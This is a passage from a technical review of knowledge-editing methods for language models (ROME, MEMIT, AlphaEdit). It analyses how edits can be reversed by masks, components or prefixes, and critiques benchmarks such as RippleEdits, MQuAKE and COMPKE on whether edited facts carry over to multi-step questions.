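They expected the ROME update to dominate the largest components because the edit makes the new object prominent. In GPT-2 XL, the first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the first component and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3 8B, it never exceeded 0.37. Dropping the first component is the same as deleting everything the layer writes along $a_1$, so if $a_1$ points along $r$, the result is the projection above.

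For each model, they reversed 310 single CounterFact edits in this way. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The table gives the most successful setting for each model. The last two columns show the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original and the altered model.

| Model | Components dropped | Next token matches the original | Still gives the new object | KL, edited | KL, reversed |
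|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.62 |

Dropping just one component restored 87.1% of the original next tokens in GPT-2 XL, but 5.5% in Llama 3, where no single component resembled the update.

When the next token after reversal matches the unedited model's, it is often not the old object. GPT-2 XL did recover the old fact, again placing the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Athens instead of Glasgow. But Qwen2.5 continued "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of" both before the edit and after its reversal, which counts as a success although neither text names a place. Some reversals also removed the new object without restoring the old one. The unedited Llama 3 gave Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian,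 the edited model gave it as Belgian, and the reversed model gave it as American. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) distinguishes removing an edit's influence from restoring the original behaviour.

The KL figures are better evidence because they cover the whole distribution. For GPT-2 XL, the reversed model's predictions are almost indistinguishable from the original's, so the edited model must still have contained nearly everything that determined them. But the figures don't show that this information was in the edited matrix.

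Reversing AlphaEdit edits suggests that much of the old fact was stored outside the edited matrices. AlphaEdit's changes are less prominent among the largest components, and Youssef and colleagues had to drop 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL to reach their best result, recovering the original next token in 81% of cases. In Llama 3, the best result was 64%, with 2,162 components dropped. Each edited matrix in Llama 3 has at most 4,096 components, so the model still produced its original next token in most cases with more than half of them missing. MEMIT edits were also harder to undo than ROME edits, with best results of 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral 7B.

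### Reading the new object from the weights

Youssef and colleagues also recovered the new object from the edited matrix alone, using EditScope, a method that trains a model to name that object. They collected 600 matrices from different edits and inserted them into the model one at a time, always with the same prompt of five artificial tokens. They trained the other weights of the edited layer until the model produced the new object for each matrix.

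On ROME matrices absent from its training data, EditScope correctly identified the new object in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy was still at least 87% for relations absent from training. The prompt contained no information about the fact, so the answer had to come from the matrix. A simple classifier also identified which of 30 relations had been edited in 64.9% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 26.6% for Llama 3, compared with 3.6% for a random baseline.

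Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's accuracy to the excessive probability that ROME gives the new object. A learned fact does not stand out this much in a single matrix. EditScope's accuracy on AlphaEdit was only 1.9% and 2.8%, but dropping components could still reverse many of the edits. An edit can therefore be hard to read from the weights even when it has not replaced the old fact.

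### One mask for many edits

Dropping components treats each edited matrix separately. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether deleting the same small set of weights would undo many different edits. They trained a binary mask $K$ and replaced the edited matrix $W'$ with the entry-by-entry product $W' \odot K$, which deletes the weights where $K$ is 0 and keeps the rest.

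Training used 3,000 ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations. Each edit had its own edited matrix, but all of them shared the mask, which was the only thing that training changed. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta D_{KL} + \max(0,\; s - 0.1) + \max\left(0,\; 3 - \log\frac{P[o]}{P[o_*]}\right)$$

where $o$ is the old object, $o_*$ the new one, $s$ the share of deleted weights, and $P$ the masked model's probability. The KL term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original model's. The next term penalizes the deletion of more than 10% of the weights, and the last one falls to zero once the old object is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

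Holmov and colleagues then applied the trained mask to 1,700 edits of other facts from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained a mask for only the last edited layer, and tested it on another 1,000. They measured how often the old object was more probable than the new one, and how often the masked model's top token matched the original model's.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Old object ahead, training edits | Old object ahead, test edits | Top token matches, test edits |
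|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old object was ahead in at most 1.7% of cases after ROME and 7.2% after MEMIT. The mask also repaired some of the general damage from ROME in GPT-2 XL. A single edit had raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama 3.2, where editing did little damage, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

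Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than erase it. Their strongest evidence is the mask's success on test edits whose subjects were absent from its training. The mask could not have memorized the answers for these subjects, so the information about each one should come from the model. This inference needs some care, because the mask could also have learned general preferences among the objects.

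### What the reversal rates measure

The baseline for the 82% should be at least about 50%, not the near-zero rates before masking. If an intervention cancelled the edit's signal in a model with no memory of the old fact, the old object would still be more probable than the new one about half the time by chance, and more often if the true answers were generally common ones. Complete recovery need not mean 100% either, since the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object a higher probability than the new one in only about 78% of the records in the original ROME tests. The ten relations here may differ from that sample, but the 82% is not the share of known facts that the mask recovered. Holmov and colleagues report that the unedited model gave the true objects an average probability of just 4.5%.

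Because the relations are shared, a mask could also learn which countries or languages tend to be true answers within a relation. Holmov and colleagues checked this with 1,000 ROME edits from ten relations that the mask had not seen. In GPT-2 XL, the old object was ahead in 77% of cases, only five points lower than before, which largely rules this out for that model. In Llama 3.2, the rate fell from 79% to 59%, not far above chance.

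Llama 3.2's probabilities are also extremely low. They averaged 0.0025% for the old object in the unedited model and 0.020% for the new object after ROME, compared with 4.5% and 86.6% in GPT-2 XL. The edits did change Llama 3.2's output, since its top token matched the original model's in only 0.5% of cases after editing. It is therefore more likely that the researchers scored a token that doesn't match the form in which the model produces the answer than that the model hardly ever gives either answer. This makes the 72% match rate for top tokens more trustworthy for Llama 3.2 than the comparison of the two objects, although a matching token may not be the old object.

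### What the mask deletes

If $\Delta$ is the ROME update, the masked matrix is

$$W' \odot K = W \odot K + \Delta \odot K$$

The mask deletes original weights along with the changes that ROME made to them. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the deleted positions had received large changes. Holmov and colleagues report that the update's average magnitude was 1.85 at the deleted positions and 18.47 over the whole matrix. Most of the edit therefore remains in the masked matrix, and the mask probably works largely by deleting original weights whose removal counteracts the edit.

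A comparison with simpler pruning methods supports this. Holmov and colleagues selected the largest weights in the edited matrix and found that setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their pre-edit values. If reversal depended only on removing the edit and keeping the old information, restoring the weights should have worked at least as well.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained masks to reverse MEMIT edits and also applied them to unedited models, which shows the masks' own effect. The share of facts stated correctly fell from 21.7% to 12.2% in GPT-2 XL and from 33.0% to 26.5% in GPT-J, but barely changed in Llama 3. The masks thus damage recall in some models, which makes them poor tools for isolating an edit. But these results also count against the idea that the masks work by making true answers more likely in general.

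Even a clean reversal would not show where the old object comes from. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that an edited fact is concentrated in the modified layer, while a fact from the model's original training is probably spread over several layers. If so, disabling the edited layer's contribution would remove the new fact and leave most of the old one, even if ROME had completely overwritten the layer's own share. This fits one of the pruning results, in which methods that deleted whole rows or columns had to remove 90% to 100% of the edited matrix to reverse 90% of edits. If that result holds when the weights are set to zero, and not only when their old values are restored, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 can prefer most old objects with almost none of the edited matrix.

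Researchers could test the edited layer itself by using only facts that the original model loses when they delete that layer's MLP output at the subject. If such a fact returned under the mask, the edited matrix would have to be supplying at least part of it.

### Whether an edit could avoid the masked weights

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while they made new ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They infer that edits depend on the masked weights and cannot work through other parts of the model.

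The drop shows that the mask interferes with ROME, but much of it could come from how ROME calculates its update. The formula assumes that every weight in the matrix is free to change, so if a mask deletes a tenth of the result, the matrix no longer returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. An update that took the mask into account could correct for this, because each coordinate of the layer's output is a weighted sum over 6,400 hidden units, and a single remaining weight on an active unit is enough to set that sum to any value. Even the most heavily masked coordinate, which lost 74.6% of its weights, still has about 1,600. ROME's standard formula therefore depends on the masked weights, although it still succeeded in more than a third of cases, and an edit that accounted for the mask might not depend on them.

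### Later MLP layers and the old object

To see how the mask works, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each attention and MLP layer adds to an object's score. In the edited GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new object's score, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13, and the attention layers after it also added much more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly. The main increase came later, in attention layers 19 to 21 and then in the MLPs of layers 20 to 22. The mask eliminated these peaks in both models.

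Apart from the peaks, the MLPs after the edited layer made similar contributions to the old and the new object. Holmov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these MLPs still process the old fact, but excessive attention to the edit keeps it from reaching the output. Cao and colleagues' attribution results seem to contradict this interpretation, because they show the MLP layers contributing less to the old object after an edit than before.

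Both findings can be true because the two studies use different units. Suppose that a late MLP layer adds 1 to the score of every city name in both the original and the edited model. In the original model, if no city is likely before this layer, the log-probability of "Paris" rises by almost 1. In the edited model, "Rome" may already have nearly all the probability, so raising both cities' scores equally hardly changes the log-probability of "Paris". The attribution method used by Cao and colleagues would show that the layer's support for "Paris" had fallen by about 1, while the scores used by Holmov and colleagues would show no change.

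We would expect a layer that promotes cities in general to contribute similarly to two cities, even though it contains no memory of where the Eiffel Tower is. To show that an MLP still stores Paris as the tower's location, one would have to find that it promotes Paris more than it promotes a third city unrelated to the tower or the edit.

The claim that edits succeed through excessive attention is also too broad. The decomposition does not separate the effect of extra attention from the effect of new content at the usual attention weights. Many of the edits that Wang and colleagues made without optimizing the attention weights still succeeded.

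### Prompts that contain the old answer

Some prompts can bring back the old object without any change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new object for an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes that prompt. For example, an edited model might name the new president of the United States when asked directly, but answer "Joe Biden" when the same prompt follows the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?".

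They used three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question about whether the old fact is true. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct then produced the old object on their CounterFact cases. Without a prefix, both methods had an efficacy of 100%.

| Prefix | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old object | 55.0% | 72.5% |
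| Old object repeated | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| Question about the old fact | 38.4% | 34.5% |

These percentages come from cases in which at least one edited model had already reverted to the old fact, so they are not general failure rates. To build the test set, Xie and colleagues used ROME to edit facts that the model knew, and kept the cases in which a prefix brought back the old object. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and merged the results. They report keeping 1,011 CounterFact cases but not how many they tried, so their figures can't be used to calculate the general failure rate. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because they used ROME but not AlphaEdit to select the cases.

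The prefixes also contain the old answer, so a model that had lost every trace of Joe Biden's presidency could still copy his name from the preceding question. A control would name a third object, for instance by asking whether the Eiffel Tower is in London after an edit that moves it to Rome. If the model then answered "London" as often as it answers "Paris" after the original prefix, that would suggest the reversions come from copying. Xie and colleagues report no such control. In the tests where Cao and colleagues restated the old fact in the prompt, the model could also have copied the answer.

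### Heads that pass on the old object

Xie and colleagues then looked for the source of the old object inside the model. They copied single residual-stream vectors from a run of the edited model with the prefix into a run without it. Copying vectors from the early layers at the last subject token made the new object less probable. Copying vectors from the later layers at the last position made the old object more probable than the new one. This reversal disappeared when they set the output of selected late attention layers to zero.

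They next used the logit lens to find attention heads whose output favoured the old object, and switched off those that gave the old object a probability above 10%. In Llama 3 with ROME edits, the average probability of the old object fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while that of the new object rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. These heads therefore cause part of the reversion, but the old object was still more probable on average without them.

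To examine the heads more closely, they split the matrix that produces a head's output into its singular components. For an input $x$, the head's output is then

$$W_O\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, b_i^\top x$$

where the left singular vectors $a_i$ are fixed and the input determines their weights $\lambda_i$. For each case, Xie and colleagues selected the vectors whose removal most reduced the old object's logit-lens probability. In one head of layer 31, the selected 5% decoded to the old object, among the top five tokens, in 62.9% of cases, and to the new object in 2.3%. They conclude that these vectors encode the old knowledge.

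That contrast is partly circular, because the vectors were chosen for their effect on the old object. Removing them while the model runs is a better test. With 5% of the vectors removed, the old object's probability fell from 61.4% to 52.8% and the new object's rose from 16.1% to 20.5%. With 10% removed, the probabilities were 48.6% and 22.7%. But a head that copies "Paris" from the prefix must also use some combination of its singular vectors to write a vector that decodes to "Paris". The ablations therefore show how the old object reaches the output, but not whether it came from the model's weights or from the prompt.

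Another of their measurements fits the copying explanation at least as well. At the last subject token, the old object ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, even with the prefix in place, so the model was evidently not rebuilding much of the old fact there. They also found that, at the last position, the old object had a lower logit-lens probability in the MLP outputs than in the MLP inputs, so the late MLPs were not its main source in these prompts either.

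Copying less easily explains why the new object weakens at the subject. The prefix comes before the subject, so it may lower the interference coefficient of the subject's key. A prefix could therefore disable part of an edit without containing the old answer.

### A prefix without the answer

Baser and colleagues trained such a prefix, made up of 16 vectors inserted before the prompt, where the embeddings of ordinary words would normally go. The prefix is the same for every fact. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts, leaving the edited model's weights unchanged, so that the model preferred the old objects and its predictions resembled the original model's. They then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. They made the edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three other methods that compute keys and values as MEMIT does, but did not test ROME.

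Across three models, the top token matched the unedited model's in 80.1% of the test cases on average. For MEMIT, the match rate was 79% in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and 84% in Llama 3. For AlphaEdit, it was 80%, 82% and 85%. A prefix trained on edits from one method worked almost as well on edits from the others. When Baser and colleagues restricted the prefix to 16 ordinary text tokens, so that anyone could type it, it still restored 49% of the top tokens.

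This experiment provides much of what the study of superficial editing lacks, because its shared prefix contains nothing about the test subjects. The model cannot copy their old objects from the prefix, so the recovered information must come from the edited model. Matching the top token is an imperfect measure here too.

The prefix also seems to improve recall in unedited models. When Baser and colleagues placed the prefix trained on MEMIT edits before prompts to these models, the share of correct answers rose from 21.7% to 39.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 33.0% to 58.9% in GPT-J and from 52.8% to 77.3% in Llama 3. Some of the answers recovered after editing may therefore result from a general improvement in recall, though that would not help with a fact the model no longer contained.

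They measured $\|\Delta k\|$, the size of what the update adds at the last subject token, with and without the prefix. The prefix reduced its sum over the edited layers by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The prefix changes the subject's key so much that the edit has only a fraction of its usual effect, and the edited and unedited models then process the prompt in nearly the same way. At the last position in the final layer, the cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 without the prefix and about 0.99 for all three with it.

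This is how an override should behave when its signal weakens. However, the edit's contribution shrank about as much for the facts the prefix failed to recover as for those it recovered, so a weaker signal is not enough to recover a fact. In the failed cases, the prefix may have disrupted the model's ordinary recall of the subject, or the edit may have removed something that the other layers could not replace. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the unedited model still gives its usual answers to the same prompts with the prefix added.

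## Whether the consequences of an edited fact follow

A model that has integrated an edit should also correctly answer questions that depend on the new fact but don't resemble the edited prompt. In 2022, Jacques Thibodeau tested ROME edits with such questions, mostly in GPT-2. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites his results as a sign that ROME changes how a model responds to particular tokens, not its concept of the subject.

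### What one key can reach

After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model placed the tower in Rome as long as the prompt named it. When Thibodeau reversed the statement so that the prompt didn't name the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the Eiffel Tower there.

Both results follow from the form of the update. A prompt about Rome's landmarks probably has no token with a large interference coefficient, so the edit barely changes what the model computes. Changing the model's answer about Rome's landmarks would take another edit, tied to the key for Rome.

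Edits can also fail when a prompt describes the subject instead of naming it. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her only through one of her films. After an edit to a fact about Jeff Bezos, prompts with his name consistently produced the new object, but "founder of Amazon" gave a less clear result. The last token of that description is "Amazon", and the key there may mostly represent the company. If the model works out that the description refers to Bezos only after the edited layer, the edited weights have already processed a different key.

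Thibodeau also edited what cheese is made from. The edit changed the answer for some individual cheeses but had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese. An edit to the concept should have carried over to the French word. However, a ROME edit's effect on another word depends on how much the two words' keys overlap, and words with the same meaning need not have similar keys.

These few examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Thibodeau found that the results varied with the prompt and the edit.

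### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues measured whether the consequences of an edit follow in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits drawn from Wikidata, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Half of the edits insert recent facts, and the others insert false facts about randomly chosen or popular subjects. For each of 54 relations, the researchers wrote rules for what else should change after an edit. The table gives examples for an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince, with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL.

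| Test | Example question | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| Composition, edited fact as the first step | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 37.9% |
| Composition, edited fact as the last step | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

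Edits carried over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. An alias often shares words with the original name, so the two may have similar keys.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Relation specificity tests facts that should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is, so an unedited model would score 100%. After a ROME edit, the model kept little more than a third of these answers. The spill-over that Wang and colleagues measured on unrelated properties of the subject is a likely cause.

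The filter makes methods harder to compare because each one is scored on a different set of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* warns against direct comparisons for this reason. In its tests with 100 edits, between 18 and 99 passed the filter, depending on the condition.

The two composition scores are surprisingly similar. If the edit depends on the subject's key, a question that mentions Prince should be easier than one that mentions only the founder of Paisley Park Records. The scoring may hide the difference. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and accepted the answer anywhere in them, so a model could trigger the edit by first writing "Prince". Cao and colleagues did find a gap on 120 edits from the set about popular subjects. When the edited fact was the first step, ROME scored 22% in GPT-2 XL and 20% in LLaMA2-7B. When it was the last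 step, the scores were 0% and 4%.

When the consequences of a ROME edit don't follow, the edit has usually still disrupted the model's old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in GPT-2 XL. The model gave the original object in 27% of them, avoided answering in 31% (for example, by writing "unknown"), and gave another wrong object or unrelated text in 42%.

The popularity of the subject also matters. On logical generalization in GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because edits to popular subjects have more consequences. Another possible reason is that the training text often states the related facts outright. If it names a celebrity's siblings many times, the model can still recall them directly after an edit changes who the celebrity's mother is.

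The models could draw many of these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability does not fully explain the low scores. Cohen and colleagues tested in-context editing, which gives the model the new fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA 7B, it outperformed ROME by 29 percentage points on average.

### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts with questions that combine two to four facts, such as "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The original answer is Emeryville, where Pixar has its headquarters. One edit changes WALL-E's creator to James Watt, and another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

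The test included only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact and every unedited fact in the new chain. The model was given three versions of each question and had to answer only one correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-J on 3,000 sets of false facts and on 1,868 real changes, such as a new head of government. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out the intermediate steps before it answers.

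| Facts | Method | All single facts recalled | Multi-step, direct | Multi-step, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Unedited | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| | ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| | MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Real changes | Unedited | 100.0% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| | ROME | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| | MEND | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods are "hard coding" new facts into the model instead of integrating them. On the false facts, chain-of-thought prompting did not help the unedited model, but it more than doubled ROME's score. Writing out an intermediate step can put the edited subject's name into the text, and the edit then acts as it does on a single-fact prompt. The name matters even for simple questions. An edit to the head of government of the "United Kingdom" is tied to that name, which the question "Who is married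 to the British Prime Minister?" doesn't contain.

These scores mix several causes of failure. A single question can require up to four edits, all of which must work. When the model fails, the scores don't show whether it returned to the old answer, repeated an edited object, or made some other mistake.

Zhong and colleagues propose MeLLo, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in a separate memory. The model splits each question into smaller ones, and MeLLo retrieves the most relevant edit for each. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts and 85.9% of those about real changes. GPT-J can therefore chain new facts when they appear in its prompt.

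### COMPKE

*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond single chains to questions with several correct answers. In one example, an edit adds San Francisco and New York to the filming locations of *Christine*. The question asks which filming locations *Christine* shares with *Pacific Heights*, so the answer should change from Los Angeles to Los Angeles and San Francisco. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of new answers that the model added and the share of unchanged answers that it kept, then averaged the two for overall accuracy. The scores below are for ROME with one edited case at a time.

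| Model | New answers added | Unchanged answers kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.6% | 17.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 24.8% | 16.1% |

A model that ignored the edit could still give the unchanged answers, so only the new answers are evidence that the model uses the edit. This makes the average misleading. On Llama 3.1, MEMIT had a higher average than ROME (19.1%), although it added only 4.9% of the new answers.

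Even the share of new answers may overstate how often the consequences of an edit follow, because Cheng and colleagues found that models with edited weights tended to give the edited object in response to any related question, whether or not it fit. But part of the difficulty comes from the questions. MeLLo, which has the edits available as text, averaged 16.0% on Llama 3.1, about the same as ROME. The main results also don't include the unedited models' scores on the original questions, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to editing.

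### Where the last step takes place

Language models often answer multi-step questions incorrectly even when they have every fact they need. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in unedited models with queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, the model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then retrieve his spouse, Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues call Lennon the bridge entity.

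They located the steps with Patchscopes, which copies an internal vector into a separate prompt to get the model to describe an entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. Patchscopes can detect information that the logit lens misses, because the vector still passes through some of the model's layers before the output.

The bridge entity usually appeared early, at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer appeared later, at the last position of the prompt. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. The method found the bridge entity at that token in only 49% of these cases, so the model may sometimes reach the answer another way.

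Biran and colleagues propose that many failures occur because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the last step. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the model could process it again. This corrected up to 66% of the failed queries with at least one pair of layers. That figure is an upper limit on what the method can repair, because it counts a success for any pair, and nobody knows in advance which pair will work. The evidence from timing is weaker, because the bridge entity appeared later on average in failed queries than in successful ones in only four of the six models. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

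This account predicts that a ROME edit can fail when a question doesn't name the edited subject. Suppose an edit at layer 5 of GPT-J changes the Burj Khalifa's location from the United Arab Emirates to Spain, and the question is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" If the model identifies the building only after layer 5, the edited weights have already acted on a key that did not represent the Burj Khalifa. The model then looks up the country in later layers, which the edit did not change.

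Editing a later layer should help with the timing, but the key must also match. ROME computes $k_*$ from texts that end with the words "Burj Khalifa". When the model infers the building from a description, the resulting vector may produce a different key, even if it carries the same information.

The edited fact may instead be the first step in answering a question. For example, after an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, the model might be asked which country the tallest building in the world is in. The question contains the edited subject, so the key can match, but the later layers must then use the edited vector to look up the tower's country. ROME optimized that vector to produce the words "Eiffel Tower" at the output, and its loss does not require the later layers to process the vector as they would the tower's name in a prompt.

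### Edits at different depths

He et al. tested the role of depth by applying ROME to GPT-J at different layers and asking two-step questions from MQuAKE, with 240 edits to the first step and 359 to the last. They also tried "redundant editing", in which they computed a ROME edit separately for each of several layers and then put all the edited layers into the model together. The table also gives accuracy on rephrased single-fact questions about the edited last step, and specificity from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits.

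| Edited layers | Two-step, first step edited | Two-step, last step edited | Single-fact question, last step edited | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results support the account. Moving an edit of the last step from layer 5 to layer 20 raised the two-step score from 3.9% to 10.0%, even though the edit became much less reliable on single-fact questions. As a share of the single-fact score, the two-step score rose from 5% to 36%. Edits to the first step showed the opposite trend, as expected if later layers still have to complete the question. However, late edits also generalized poorly to rephrased questions about the first step, which must explain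 part of that decline.

The jump to 39.8% with six edited layers is less convincing. If the edited fact is the last step, the correct answer is the edited object itself, so a model that answers "Spain" too readily will get these questions right without connecting the tallest building to the Burj Khalifa. The other scores suggest that this happened often. Specificity fell to 17.0%, and the model correctly answered 50.1% of questions such as which building is the tallest in the world, compared with 74.9% after an edit to layer 5 alone.

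Edits to the first step serve as a control because the model must look up the correct answer from the edited object, such as France for the Eiffel Tower, so repeating that object doesn't help. On these edits, redundant editing lowered the score from 28.3% to 23.3%. Copies of an edit in later layers may make the fact available at the right time, but the gain from redundancy is poor evidence that they do.

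### Editing the components used in inference

Other researchers have designed methods around the same account. IFMET edits both early and late MLP layers. CaKE (2025) generates multi-step examples that use the edited fact and trains the model on them. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) propose MCircKE, which searches for the components involved in a multi-step answer and then trains only those.

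To find these components, they run the model on a multi-step prompt and on a corrupted version with a different subject. In one example, the prompt asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the corrupted prompt replaces him with Lionel Messi. They then estimate the importance of each connection $e$ between two components:

$$\phi(e) \approx \left(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right)\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x(j/m))}{\partial x_e}$$

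Here $x_e$ is the activity passing along the connection, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the model's output. The sum averages the gradient over $m = 5$ points on a straight path from the corrupted input to the original one. A connection scores highly if its activity differs between the two prompts and this difference affects the output. MCircKE keeps the highest-scoring connections (10,000 in GPT-2 XL) and trains a low-rank change to each weight matrix involved. Unlike CaKE, it trains only on the edited fact.

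Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 3,000 MQuAKE cases. In the table, LoRA is ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank changes across the model.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: single fact | GPT-2 XL: multi-step | GPT-J: single fact | GPT-J: multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| LoRA | 52.9% | 25.6% | 47.6% | 9.8% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

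The results for ROME differ considerably from those of Zhong and colleagues, who found that GPT-J recalled 88.3% of individual ROME edits but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions. The two studies evidently use different measures, so comparisons between methods are meaningful only within each study. Even within a study, part of the newer methods' advantage comes from installing the single facts more reliably.

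An ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large is more informative because it varies which components are trained. Training the selected circuit gave 73.2% accuracy on single facts and 67.7% on multi-step questions. Training only the MLPs gave 58.9% and 26.0%, and training the whole network gave 61.4% and 39.3%. Changes to attention therefore seem to help the model use a new fact in multi-step answers. Training random sets of connections gave 15.1% on multi-step questions but also only 26.4% on single facts, so it is a weak control for whether the circuit is specific to inference.

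These gains are consistent with the late-lookup account but do not establish it. CaKE's training data contain multi-step uses of the new fact, so its success could come from practice with such questions, whatever the cause of the original failures. MCircKE avoids this problem, but it finds its circuit with a prompt built from the facts of the same case, which provides information about the kind of inference the test requires. Someone who updates a deployed model can't list every question in which the fact might matter.

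The tests also don't rule out that MCircKE makes the model produce the edited object too readily. In many MQuAKE questions, including the one about WALL-E, the correct answer is the object of an edited fact. Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects on two general benchmarks, where scores changed by less than 0.3%, but these contain few questions about the edited subject. Their logit-lens results are a little more specific, showing that when the edit changed the first step, the new bridge entity's median rank in the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. The edit therefore makes the bridge entity more available during a multi-step question, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to find the answer.

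### Training on documents that assume the fact

Another way to implant a fact is to fine-tune the model on many synthetic documents that treat it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares this method with direct weight edits by how deeply the model believes the fact. It tests whether the fact carries over to related questions, whether the model maintains it when challenged, and whether the model represents it like facts it learned as true, according to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal vectors. Direct edits did not implant facts deeply by these measures. Synthetic documents often did, but less reliably when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

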